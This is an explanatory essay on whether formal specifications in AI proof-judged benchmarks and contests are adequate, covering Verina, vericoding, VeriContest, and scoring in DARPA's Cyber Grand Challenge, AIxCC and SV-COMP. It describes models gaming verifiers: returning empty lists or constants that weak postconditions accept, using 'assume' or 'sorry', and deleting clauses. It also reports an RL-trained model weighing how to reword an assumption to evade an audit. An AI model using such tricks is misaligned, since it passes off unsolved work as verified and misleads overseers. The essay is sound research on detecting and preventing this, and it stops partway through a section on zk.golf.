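# Scoring whether specifications are adequate in AI competitions judged by formal proof

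## What does a proof show about an entry, and what does it leave open?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as a precise description requires, with a computer checking every step of the proof. It took so much work that it was long confined to safety-critical software, but language models have made both programs and proofs easier to write, and several AI benchmarks and competitions now use it to judge entries. An entrant, usually an AI system, submits a program with a proof, and the entry scores if a machine accepts the proof. The proof covers every input, including those nobody would have thought to test. But the machine checks only that the program meets the description, so an entrant who proves that a useless program meets a weak description can win the same points as one who solved the task.

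### Specifications, verifiers and proofs

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do. It usually has two parts. The *precondition* defines which inputs the program has to work on, and the *postcondition* defines which outputs are correct for each of those inputs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks, gives the example of deleting the item at position k from a list. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list (positions count from zero). The postcondition is that the result is one item shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place earlier.

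A *verifier* is the program that checks the proof that code meets its specification. Verifiers come in two main styles. Dafny and Verus (which is for Rust programs) pass the logical work to an automatic solver, and the user supplies hints. The most important hints are loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Lean is a proof assistant, in which the user builds the argument explicitly, often with automated tactics, and a small core program called the kernel checks the result.

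Write P(x) for "input x meets the precondition", Q(x, y) for "output y is acceptable for input x", and M(x) for the output of program M on x. When the verifier accepts a proof, it has established this:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, M(x)) holds.

The proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody would have thought to test. Dafny also rejects any program that might run forever on a permitted input. But the precondition P and postcondition Q come from the specification as written, so the proof doesn't show that the program does the intended task. It also doesn't show anything the postcondition omits, such as how long the program takes to run.

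The meaning of a written specification can change even if its text does not. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, points out that a successful Lean check shows correctness only relative to the statement as Lean reads it, including all the definitions it depends on. For example, Lean's library has a term for "the greatest element of a set". An entrant who redefines that term as "an element of the set" can make a theorem that uses it much easier to prove.

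### Sorting a list

For the task "sort a list of integers from smallest to largest", every list of integers is a permitted input, so the precondition is always true and the specification's adequacy depends entirely on the postcondition.

A natural first try is "the output is ordered", meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no items out of order. The proof is a line or two. So add "the output has the same length as the input". Now the entrant returns a list of zeros. Add "the output is a rearrangement of the input", meaning that every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input, and the tricks stop. For integers only one list qualifies: the smallest value has to come first, as many times as it occurs, then the next smallest, and so on to the end. (Sorting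 people by age would be different, because two thirty-year-olds could come out in either order.)

A specification can fail in other ways too. Suppose its author restricts the length of the list with the precondition "longer than 10 items and shorter than 5". No list meets it, so there is no input on which a program could be wrong, and the formula above holds for any program that terminates. Or suppose the author writes "strictly increasing" but means "ordered". An input with a repeated value has no strictly increasing rearrangement, so no program can succeed on it.

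Here are the five versions, with the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Specification | Accepted outputs for [3, 1, 3] | What an entrant can prove correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Every ordered list, including the empty one | A program that returns the empty list |
| Ordered, same length | Every ordered list of three integers | A program that returns zeros |
| Ordered, a rearrangement of the input | [1, 3, 3] only | A program that sorts |
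| The same, for lists longer than 10 and shorter than 5 | Irrelevant, as the input is not permitted | Any program that terminates |
| Strictly increasing, a rearrangement of the input | None | Nothing |

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle column to make the cases exact. Let A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)} be the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts for input x.

- A specification is *single-output* if at least one input meets the precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x. Silva and colleagues call this "strong".
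- It is "weak", in their vocabulary, if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x.
- It is *vacuous* if no input meets the precondition.
- It is *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some permitted x.

These labels depend only on how many outputs a specification accepts, which is a poor guide to whether it accepts the right ones. "Ordered from largest to smallest, and a rearrangement of the input" is a single-output specification. For [3, 1, 3] it accepts only [3, 3, 1], which is the wrong answer to the task. Conversely, the task "return any position at which the value occurs" should have several acceptable outputs, and a specification that allows them all is "weak" in the DafnyCert sense even though nothing is wrong with it.

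Judging a specification therefore takes a second set of terms, which relate it to the task. An *adequate* specification accepts the behaviour the task intends and rejects the rest. A specification is *too weak* if it accepts some unintended behaviour, and *too strong* if it rejects some intended behaviour. The largest-to-smallest specification is both. An entrant can also weaken a specification by restricting the inputs it covers. If the precondition of the sorting task becomes "the list has no repeated values", a program that drops repeated values passes, because the proof no longer has to cover the lists that the program gets wrong. The vacuous specification is the extreme case, because it excludes every list.

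Many papers discuss these two faults under the names "soundness" and "completeness", but the definitions vary, so they are worth checking in each paper. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound when it accepts only correct programs and complete when it accepts every correct program. Other papers swap the two terms. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, use "sound" more loosely, for a specification in which they found no error of either kind.

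A passing proof shows that the specification is feasible. If program M meets the specification, then M(x) is a member of A(x) for every permitted x, so none of those sets is empty. The specification could still be vacuous, too weak, or precise about the wrong thing.

### Who writes the specification

Whose mistake it is depends on the format of the contest.

Some organisers supply the formal specification themselves. The entrant then writes the program and the proof, or only the proof if the organisers supply the program as well. Any error in the specification is then the organisers' own, provided they check that the entrant has not altered the statement. If they forgot the rearrangement clause in the sorting task, an entrant can return zeros and still prove what the organisers set. If they wrote "strictly increasing", no entrant can score, because a list with repeated elements has no strictly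 increasing rearrangement. Both kinds of error happen in practice. *Vero* (2026) lists specifications that no program satisfies among the errors that survive a curator's review, and Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications in the benchmark CLEVER arguably wrong.

Other competitions give entrants a plain-language description and leave them to write the specification. Verina has a task of this kind, in which a model reads the description and writes the precondition and postcondition. The entrant can introduce an error by misreading the task or on purpose, and has an incentive to require too little because a weaker specification makes the proof easier. For the sorting task, an entrant who specifies only that "the output is ordered" has almost nothing to prove. The organisers can also cause a mismatch by writing an ambiguous description. "Sort the list" leaves open whether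 repeated values should be kept, so an entrant could write a defensible specification that differs from the one the organisers had in mind.

Entrants can also start from existing code. In *VeriBench*, AI systems take Python programs and produce formal versions of them in Lean. The entrant again writes the specification and can again make it too weak, but can also copy the original programmer's bugs into it. Suppose the existing sorting routine drops repeated values. An entrant who studies the code carefully may write "strictly increasing, and containing exactly the values that occur in the input". This specification is feasible, single-output and true of the program, so the proof succeeds even though the specification requires the bug. The Lean program may also differ from the Python program it is meant to represent.

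### How often AI systems now find the proof

This would matter less if proofs were very hard to find, since few entries would get far enough for the specification to affect the result. Proofs were that hard to find in 2025. In the first version of their paper *VERINA*, Ye and colleagues had language models prove in Lean that a supplied program met a supplied specification. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, succeeded on 3.6% of the tasks with one try, and on 22.2% when it could revise its proof 64 times in response to Lean's error messages. In the published version, the best single-try figure is 4.9%, for OpenAI's o3.

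Figures for later systems on the same benchmark run from 15% to 100%, and most of that spread seems to come from the set-up.

The lowest results come from Stanford, where Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues (*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*) gave two general-purpose models the formal specification and had each write its own program. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, seeing Lean's errors after each, and then up to 50 to prove it incorrect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved it correct on 29 of the 189 tasks (15.3%), and GPT-5.1 did so on 35 (18.5%). Counting only the programs that reached the proof stage, Opus proved about one in five correct and GPT-5.1 about one in four. The models worked from fixed prompts, and each response was limited to 4,096 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), which is tight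 for a long Lean proof.

Coding agents, which let a language model search libraries, edit files and run the verifier as it works, do far better. Sosso and colleagues gave agents the specification and the program, leaving only the proof to write, and allowed three independent attempts at each problem. Of the 183 Verina entries the researchers considered correct, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proved 136, and a more elaborate agent built on it proved 159. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than the one that scored 15.3% at Stanford.

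The Stanford models had to prove things about their own code, which could explain part of that difference but is unlikely to be the main reason. In *P³* (2026), agents with Lean tools also wrote both the program and the proof from Verina's specifications. The baseline agents solved 59.3% to 68.8% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the paper's planning method reached 72.0% to 74.6%. Lwin's results on a 100-task subset of another benchmark, VeriSoftBench, drawn from real Lean projects, also suggest that the choice of agent affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 93 tasks inside OpenAI's agent Codex and 67 inside the agent OpenCode.

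The highest scores come from companies reporting on their own products and need careful interpretation. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) announced one such result for the company Harmonic on 3 December 2025. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the system proved 160 of the 189 statements and proved 23 others false by finding inputs on which the supplied program breaks the supplied specification. The 96.8% counts both. Refuting a false statement takes real work and is useful to the organisers, but the system proved only 84.7% of the statements true. Sosso and colleagues found only 6 faulty entries in Verina and do not explain the difference from Harmonic's 23. They may have had a different version of the benchmark, or some of the statements their agents failed to prove may be false.

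Logical Intelligence (2026), in a press release of 21 May, claimed that its agent Aleph scored 100% on Verina, "independently confirmed by benchmark authors". The week before, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) had made the same claim and noted that Verina has no public leaderboard. Only the vendor has reported the confirmation, so the figure should count as unconfirmed until Verina's authors publish a confirmation themselves. Nobody can prove a false statement, and Harmonic had already refuted 23 of Verina's 189 statements. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models also proved that 12 specifications in a translated version of Verina were infeasible. A score of 100% must therefore include refutations, come from a repaired version of the benchmark, or measure some other task. Logical Intelligence does not specify which, but it lists Harmonic's 96.8% beside its own score, which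 suggests that it counted refutations too.

On Verina, a good agent probably proves about three quarters or more of the statements, and some of the rest are probably unprovable. Results from October 2026 on other benchmarks are higher. Under the benchmark's own rules, Claude Code and Codex solved 93 to 100 of the 100 tasks in Lwin's VeriSoftBench subset without extra tools. The range fell to 82 to 89 when Lwin excluded proofs that depend on assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones.

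Results have improved fastest on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the problems on a single attempt in Verus. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all of them, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The two results are not directly comparable, and the later one comes from the makers of the tool. They used a newer model, allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, and restated every specification for Lean, which could have accidentally weakened some. They ran 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's tests and had an agent review others. The reviews found nothing wrong, but in two groups totalling 178 specifications, the agent checked only a sample. The improvement does not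 seem to come from Lean alone, because Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when it worked in Verus itself.

Large programs remain harder. The best result with Claude Opus 4.7 on the library-sized tasks in *P³* was 22.2%. But for a single function with a fixed specification, the proof is no longer much of an obstacle, so a contest that lets entrants write the specification can no longer rely on the difficulty of the proof to keep out trivial entries. Writing the specification was far from solved when VeriContest appeared. GPT-5.5's first attempt passed the benchmark's checks on 48.31% of the problems.

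## How do weak specifications let entries score, and how often?

An entry can score without doing the intended work if it returns a constant that a weak postcondition accepts, relies on a precondition that no input meets, calls a helper function in the specification that already computes the answer, or assumes the fact it was supposed to prove. Organisers can reject an entry of the last kind because its proof is faulty. The other three kinds have valid proofs, so organisers can prevent them only by improving the specification.

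### Returning a constant

Nobody is likely to write "the output is ordered" and think that it describes sorting, but a subtler version of that mistake got into a real benchmark. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. ("Vericoding" is their word for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification.) One of the Lean tasks, which came from the benchmark CLEVER, is to sort a list and remove repeated values. Its postcondition requires the output to be ordered and adds, for every value x:

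x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output.

The right answer satisfies this postcondition, but so does the empty list. A value missing from the output occurs there zero times, so both halves of the "if and only if" are false and the condition holds. For the input [5, 3, 5], the postcondition accepts [3, 5], but also [3], [5] and []. A language model returned [] and proved it correct. The author needed two separate conditions: a value is in the output if and only if it is in the input, and no value occurs twice in the output.

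Another task in the same benchmark is to compute the convolution of two lists of numbers, which combines them by multiplying and adding. The postcondition specifies only the length of the result, so a program that returns a list of zeros of that length satisfies it.

### Relying on a contradictory precondition

Any program that terminates passes a vacuous specification, such as the one that requires a list to have more than 10 items and fewer than 5. The verifier assumes the precondition when it checks a program, and any postcondition follows from a contradictory precondition, so improving the postcondition makes no difference.

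Such a contradiction is harder to spot when the precondition combines several helper functions from elsewhere in the file. A milder version is a precondition that excludes only the difficult inputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways a model can raise its score by changing the problem.

### Calling a helper that computes the answer

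Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a task named Farm-area. The program receives a farm's dimensions, a and b, and must return the remaining area. The specification defines a function, RemainingFarmArea, as a × b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition requires the result to equal that function's value. The entry calls the function itself, which leaves almost nothing to prove.

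If the formula is right, the program is right on every permitted input, so the specification may well be adequate. But the organisers wanted to test whether the entrant could work out the answer, and they included it in the specification. The equivalent for sorting is a specification that defines a function called "sort" and then requires the output to equal sort(input).

Dafny and Verus let an author mark a function as "ghost", which means that specifications and proofs can use it but running code can't. The entrant then has to write out the computation, but can still copy it from the function's definition. Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions but call them only a partial remedy, and they expect some leakage from almost any specification. How much leakage an author can avoid depends on the task. An author can specify the result of sorting as "ordered, and a rearrangement of the input"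 without giving a method for sorting, but it is hard to specify the area of a farm without writing down the formula.

### Assuming the missing fact

Verifiers have commands, such as "sorry" in Lean and "assume" in Dafny, that make them accept a statement without proof. These are useful while a proof is unfinished. But unless the organisers reject entries that contain them, an entrant can return the input list unchanged, add "assume that the output is ordered", and pass. "Assume false" is even more powerful because every statement follows from it, just as with a contradictory precondition.

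An entrant who can edit the whole file can also replace the postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues prevented the models from editing the specification and ran a script that searched each entry for known bypasses. They also prepared for a trick that no model tried, in which a model opens a comment in one editable section and closes it in a later one, so that the specification in between becomes part of the comment.

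### What a model learns when proofs earn rewards

Reinforcement learning is good for finding weaknesses like these because the model tries each task many times and training pushes it towards whatever scored. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on Dafny versions of problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Programs earned the full reward if Dafny verified them and part of it if they only compiled.

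On problems held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 after 430 training steps, but this does not mean the model learned verified programming. Tan read the model's programs for the five problems logged at every checkpoint. For Cowbell Packing, the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, and the model's entire program sets the result to 0. For Farm-area, the model calls the helper. The model also drifted towards code that compiled but did not verify, which earned partial credit.

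Five problems are enough to show that the model used these shortcuts but not how often, so nobody can say what share of the 0.581 came from them. The 0.581 also includes the partial credit, so it isn't the share of problems solved. Tan also found that the verified programs were mostly short, and that the output for each logged problem settled early in training and then hardly changed. Both findings are consistent with a model that has learned a few templates, although easy problems would also produce short programs.

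To remedy this, Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the plain-language description, and on how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept the tasks that were at least fairly faithful, were not trivially easy, and leaked at most a little of the solution. This left 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark. The filter removed 71% of the tasks derived from APPS, whose specifications a language model had generated, and 34% of those from DafnyBench, a collection of programs and specifications written by people. It also removed sound tasks for being too easy, so neither percentage is a rate of faulty specifications.

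Rewards were much harder to earn on the filtered tasks. The average reward on held-out tasks started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. Removing weak specifications probably explains some of the difference from the first run, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because Tan also widened the pool from APPS to the whole benchmark, changed the answer format and removed the easiest problems. Later, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each filtered task, with Dafny's error messages provided between attempts. Its answers passed verification on 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 32.5% at its best. That run also had a penalty of −0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier.

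### Letting an audit overrule the verifier

Ma and colleagues built their whole scoring scheme around that kind of penalty. Their models work as agents, with up to 20 turns to write a program, run the verifier, read the errors and submit. They must return the specification they were given unchanged. Every submission goes through a two-part audit. A specification check extracts the preconditions, postconditions and related declarations from the submitted program and compares them with the originals. It ignores layout and comments but fails any entry that drops, weakens or strengthens a clause. A proof check searches for unchecked assumptions, axioms, unfinished proofs and commands that switch verification off.

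The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof check fails) + 2 (if the program verifies and passes the audit).

Here Ω, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of the required facts that the program proves. A complete and honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the entrant changed the specification scores between −1 and 0. A program that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

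Before this training, the models failed the audit on 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on model size. By the end, the largest model's failure rate was close to zero on DafnyBench and 0.4% on code generation in SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on changes to real Python projects. The starting figures may include accidents as well as deliberate cheating, because the audit also catches clauses that a model loses or garbles by accident when it has to return a whole file.

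One episode looks deliberate. The model recognized that no output could satisfy the specification, then completed the proof with an unchecked assumption. The verifier reported that everything was proved, but the audit rejected the result. In the next turn, the model considered whether an assumption worded differently would pass the proof check. It might have, because the check only looks for constructs on a forbidden list.

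The audit also takes the supplied specification as given. An entry that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing would pass it with full marks, because the entrant has changed nothing in the task and added no unproved assumptions. The audit likewise accepts any unproved assumption that the task's author put in. Ma and colleagues had to drop seven DafnyBench tasks because the supplied code still contained a way around the verifier.

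### How often are supplied specifications faulty?

Bursuc and colleagues made the most direct estimate by reading five randomly chosen successful entries for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from one formal language to another. Many of the faults in Verus came from translation, and some of those in Lean came from the original benchmarks. In Dafny, the researchers recorded no problem except redundant lemmas, though they noted that models gave trivial solutions where the specification was weak.

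In one poor translation from Dafny to Verus, the original task refers to a function for splitting text into lines without defining it. The model that translated the task made up a definition that returns a single line reading "dummy" whatever the text is. It also replaced the test for valid inputs with "true".

These percentages are rough. The sample took at most five entries from each of 25 combinations of language and source, so it had at most 125 entries, and 9% of that is about 11. Sampling only successful entries also distorts the percentages in both directions. It excludes infeasible specifications, which nobody can meet, and probably over-represents weak ones, which are easier to meet. Each combination also counted equally, whatever its size, so FVAPPS contributed at most five entries even though it supplies more than a third of the benchmark's usable tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report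 FVAPPS results separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks, as one would expect if many of the FVAPPS tasks were nearly trivial, although other differences between the sources could contribute.

The share of faulty specifications varies widely between benchmarks. Sosso and colleagues faulted about half of CLEVER's specifications but very few of Verina's, so a reader deciding how far to trust a score needs the figure for that benchmark rather than an average across several.

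Faults that deny entrants points are easier to overlook than faults that give points away, because an impossible task looks just like a hard one. A developer who works in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada with its own verifier, found examples while translating a set of tasks, apparently from the vericoding benchmark. According to the forum thread *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, four tasks had self-contradictory postconditions, so no program could meet them. Another was unprovable because of supplied code that entrants weren't allowed to edit. The developer had noticed none of these faults while looking only at scores.

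The thread doesn't list the tasks or give the size of the set, and nobody seems to have checked the report independently, so it isn't enough to estimate a rate. The 26 translated tasks in the same developer's earlier post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, aren't a reliable total. All 26 had solutions that verified, which an infeasible specification can't have, so either the four infeasible specifications come from elsewhere or one of the posts is mistaken.

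The developer's other example is a task on cumulative products, which eight of nine leading models solved in Dafny and none solved in Verus or Lean. The developer blames the translation, because Dafny's integers have no upper limit, whereas a translation to fixed-size integers requires a proof that the product stays within the limit. This explanation is convincing for Verus but less so for Lean, whose ordinary integers are also unlimited. Still, three models given the correct loop invariant for the SPARK version wrote the right algorithm and failed anyway, so their programming ability was not the obstacle there.

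The developer wants every benchmark to ship with a proof that each task can be satisfied. A verified reference solution is such a proof, and organisers often have one already. Ma and colleagues applied the same rule when they prepared a set of 106 programs for Nagini, a verifier for Python, and discarded 14 because the supplied solution failed to verify with their tools. The rule would exclude infeasible specifications but not weak ones. Cowbell Packing, for example, would pass because a program that returns 0 is a verified solution.

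Specifications written without help from language models also contain errors. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved important properties of them. Three of the bugs were in the specifications, and most of the rest were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The developers were specialists and had no points to gain from writing weak specifications.

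### Exploiting a specification, or answering it

Bursuc and colleagues still consider the faulty specifications they found to be "perfectly valid vericoding tasks, just different tasks than originally intended", and they see writing good specifications as the author's job.

This seems right as a judgement on the entrant. In their main experiments, the model received the formal specification without a plain-language description. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, and doesn't mention packing cowbells, the model has no way to infer that anything more was wanted. Returning 0 is then a correct answer, and calling it cheating blames the entrant for the organisers' mistake.

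It is a much weaker defence of the score. Bursuc and colleagues report that at least one model solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, and they present the benchmark as a step towards software without bugs. A task that accepts a constant adds as much to that percentage as one that requires a working algorithm. The percentage is still a fair measure of how often models can satisfy the specifications in the file, but most readers want to know how often models can produce the program that somebody needed. Weak specifications inflate that estimate because a solution can pass them without being that program.

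Whether an entrant has exploited a specification depends on what it knew and what it controlled. In the sorting task, the postcondition "the output is ordered" accepts an empty list. An entrant who sees only that postcondition and returns the empty list has answered correctly. An entrant who also sees the instruction "sort this list" and still returns the empty list has noticed the gap and used it. If the entrant wrote the postcondition after reading the instruction, it created the gap itself, and the final program doesn't show whether it did so deliberately. An entrant who receives the full specification and deletes the clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input has broken the rules, regardless of intent.

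Organisers can justifiably reject an entry that deletes a clause or assumes the conclusion. If the weak specification was their own, they should repair it and run the task again, since taking points from one entrant leaves the same gap open for the next. Training is harder to handle. The model that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing did nothing wrong on that problem, but each reward for that answer made it more likely to produce similar answers to later problems.

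## What have competitions done to stop trivial entries from scoring?

Security competitions faced this problem before AI systems could write proofs, because the easiest way to make a program secure is to stop it doing anything. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran two of them, the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Neither scored mathematical proofs. The "proofs of vulnerability" that entrants submitted were inputs that made a program misbehave, and the organisers judged repairs by running tests. Tests can be too weak in the same way as specifications, so the organisers had to guard against similar tricks.

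### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), fully automatic systems received programs they had never seen, each with a security flaw. A system had to return a repaired program, and could earn more by submitting an attack that exploited the flaw. The designers of the scoring, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, note how easy it is to write a program with perfect security: it does nothing. They also had too many submissions for human judges, so the formula had to exclude such programs automatically. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, gives it as

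score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability measures how well the repaired program still works, security measures how well it resists attack, and evaluation measures whether the team found an attack of its own.

To measure availability, each program's author wrote a generator that could produce thousands of tests, and the logic for checking each response. The organisers took availability as the lower of two figures, one computed from the share of tests passed and the other from the extra memory, processor time and file size that the repair needed. In the qualifying round, an overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and a repair that doubled the memory or the processor time scored zero.

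Suppose the service sorts lists that users send. If a team replaces it with a program that always returns the empty list, the flaw is probably gone, but the new program fails almost every test. Availability drops to about zero, and because the formula multiplies the scores, full marks for security can't make up for it.

The opposite trick is to return the flawed program unchanged, which passes every test. In the qualifying round, the organisers ran the original author's attacks against each repaired program and set its security score to zero unless it stopped at least one. They multiplied this score by two others, so an unchanged program scored 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. A perfect repair scored 2, or 4 if the entry also included a working attack.

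This second safeguard disappeared in the final, where seven systems attacked each other's services over 96 rounds. The organisers expected the authors' attacks to stop working once teams had replaced their programs, so they counted only attacks by competitors. Security was now 1 if a competitor broke the service in that round and 2 otherwise, and never 0. Replacing a program also took the service offline for a round, during which the team scored no points for that service.

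A team that did nothing scored 2 for every round in which nobody broke its service, the same as a team with a perfect repair. Competitors broke only 20 of the 82 services. Price and colleagues conclude that the better strategy was to leave a flawed program alone until somebody attacked it successfully, and that the authors' attacks might have given teams more reason to repair it.

Teams also found a way around the performance measure. The organisers wanted repairs that fixed the specific flaw, and expected the limits on memory and time to discourage general-purpose defences that only mask it. But many of the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero, so the organisers padded them with an embedded PDF and a calculation over its contents. Neither affected what the program did, so teams could delete both and use the freed memory and time for general-purpose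 defences.

Price and colleagues advise organisers to work out in advance how many points a scoring formula would give a team that does nothing, one that only defends and one that only attacks. Organisers of a proof contest can do the same before it opens by entering the empty list, the constant zero and a contradictory precondition.

### AIxCC

AIxCC (2023–2025) used real open-source software written in C and Java. In the August 2025 final, seven systems built around language models worked for about 143 hours without human help. A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that demonstrated a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that repaired it.

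AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) requires a patch to build and to pass all available functional tests, which may include the project's public tests and extra ones from the organisers. The patch must also stop every known crash from the flaw it targets, including those found by rival teams, so a patch that blocks only the input its author knew about fails if a rival has found another. Entrants can't edit the tests or fix a flaw by editing the harness that feeds inputs to the program.

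Under the heading "No Superman Defenses", the rules also ban unrealistic patches that hide a flaw. Their example is a program that crashes because it releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory stops the crash, but the program then never releases any. A short functional test could easily miss that, so AIxCC also planned to review patches after the round.

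To discourage guessing, AIxCC multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. Inaccurate submissions included inputs that caused no crash, patches that didn't build, patches that fixed no known flaw, and duplicate patches. The penalty is mild for a team that is mostly right and grows quickly for one that is mostly wrong. A team that was accurate 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one at 50% lost 6%, and one at 10% would have lost about two thirds.

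Unlike other bad patches, a patch that built but failed the functional tests didn't count as inaccurate, though it scored nothing. According to the rules, this was because developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results, and entrants might have no way to run the tests. The exemption is fair to entrants, but it also let a system submit patches that damaged the program, without penalty, until one happened to pass.

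According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the team Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and finished third with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Without penalties, Theori would have finished second.

The functional tests were a weaker safeguard. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran two AI agents on the final's flaws under laboratory conditions, giving them inputs that triggered each flaw. Two reviewers then examined patches that had built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval, a simple security agent that was also part of the winning team's system. Some patches arbitrarily limited how many times a loop could run without fixing the cause of the infinite loop. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at edges.

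Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the rates for current systems may be quite different. The rates also don't cover the complete systems that competed, several of which had extra checks. But more than a third of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, even though the agents had no reason to cheat.

### Contests that fix the property

Formal verification can replace the tests, but somebody still has to choose what to prove. In SV-COMP, an annual competition for automatic verification tools, the organisers make that choice instead of the entrants. They supply each program with a property from a short fixed list, such as never reaching a marked error or never accessing memory it shouldn't, and the tool has to decide whether the property holds.

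In SV-COMP, entrants can't weaken the specification, so the trivial entry is a tool that always answers "holds". The competition gives 2 points for a correct "holds" and takes away 32 for a wrong one, so that tool loses points overall unless more than 94% of the programs satisfy their specifications. Tools must also supply evidence, called a witness, that other tools can check.

Another way to deal with guessing is to require a proof for either answer. In an AI competition described on Reservoir, the package registry for Lean, entrants decide whether one algebraic law implies another. In the first stage they answered yes or no, so a guess could score. In the second stage they must submit either a Lean proof of the implication or a finite counterexample, and a program checks it.

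Fixed properties work because they apply to almost any program, and this is also their main limitation. A sorting program that always returns the empty list reaches no error and misuses no memory, so it satisfies all the usual safety properties. SV-COMP is a fair test of verification tools, but its properties can't show whether a program does what somebody wanted.

### Contests with human judges

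In VerifyThis, unlike in SV-COMP, teams write the specification themselves. Each team of one or two people receives a problem in ordinary language, often with an outline of the algorithm, and has a limited time to write a specification and prove that a program meets it, using a verifier of its choice. The judges consider how much of the problem the team proved, as well as whether the proof is correct. If a team verifying a sorting program proves only that the output is ordered, its proof is valid, but a judge can see that the team hasn't proved that the output is a rearrangement of the input. This depends on the judges noticing, and it would take a lot of work for a benchmark with thousands of entries.

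The contest behind the *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort* combines automatic checks with a committee. Rust's standard library contains "unsafe" functions, which are free of memory errors only if the caller meets certain conditions. Each challenge names the functions to verify, the errors to exclude and usually a cash reward. The entrant writes the preconditions and postconditions and proves them with an approved tool.

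Entrants can't change the library's runtime behavior, so a trivial entry has to be one with a trivial specification. The project's tutorial includes an example in which Kani, one of the approved tools, successfully proves the statement "true". The example is meant to teach the commands, but it also shows why a successful run can't be enough to earn the reward.

At least two committee members must approve each submission. They check that it meets the challenge's success criteria and that its specifications include the safety conditions in the library's documentation. They also look for preconditions that restrict the inputs too much, since an entrant could otherwise "verify" a dangerous function by excluding every dangerous input.

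The contest's template for new challenges suggests a partly automatic defence against impossible preconditions. A challenge can require entrants to verify a function and also prove that a certain number of its callers are safe. If the verification tool makes each of those callers meet the function's precondition, an entrant who writes an impossible one can't complete the callers' proofs. A precondition that is only slightly too restrictive might still pass if none of the chosen callers needs the inputs it excludes.

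### zk.golf

The company zkSecurity opened zk.golf in July 2026. Entrants compete to build the most efficient circuit, a component of zero-knowledge proofs. The organisers write the specifications, and an entry is valid only if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets its specification.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a claim about secret data is true without revealing the data. To use one, a developer must first express the claim as a circuit, a list of equations between inputs, outputs and auxiliary values. The circuit accepts an output for a given input if some choice of auxiliary values makes all the equations true. Smaller circuits take less computation to use, but a missing equation can let someone "prove" a false claim.

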